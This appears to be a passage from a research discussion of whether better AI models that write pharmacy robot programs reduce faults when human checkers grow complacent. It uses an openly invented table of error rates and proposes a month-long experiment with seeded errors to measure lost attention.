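The number of faulty programs that end up running depends on both:

$$\text{faulty programs that run} = \text{share that are faulty} \times \text{share of those that people miss}$$

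Suppose an old model gets 20% of programs wrong and people miss 40% of the faulty ones, so that eight in every 100 programs run with a fault. The table shows what could happen with a better model. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Faulty programs | Faults that people miss | Faulty programs that run, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| Somewhat better | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Much better | 5% | 90% | 4.5 |
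| Much better, with no checking | 5% | 100% | 5 |

Careless checking more than cancels out the improvement from the somewhat better model. It can't cancel out the improvement from the much better one, because only five programs in 100 would be faulty even if nobody checked them. In general, carelessness alone can't make things worse than before once the new model's error rate is lower than the share of all programs that used to be faulty and get past people. This is a strong argument that large improvements in models will help even if people become complacent.

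Better models may reduce errors less at work than on a fixed test, because people may give them harder jobs, such as an engraving station instead of a simple pick-and-place. A company might also remove other safeguards, such as calling an integrator, because the model seems reliable. The remaining faults may be harder to see. If most of them are physical, as Du and colleagues' results suggest, a pharmacist's knowledge could become less useful for checking programs as models improve.

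The severity of the faults also matters. One contaminated medicine may be worse than five spilled cylinders, even though it adds only one fault to a simple count and the spills add five.

The existing studies can't show which effect is stronger. The experiment with GPT-5.1 used a different robot, interface and task from the ones with GPT-4, and none of these studies followed people long enough to detect a decline in their attention. PRAISE provides even less evidence about this, since each session lasted 40 minutes at most.

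Researchers could test this without waiting for a better model by having two groups of pharmacists or technicians use the same interface for a month, with seeded errors in 30% of one group's programs and 3% of the other's. Both groups would then check the same set of programs in simulation, and the difference in how many faults they caught would show how much attention people lose when errors are rare.
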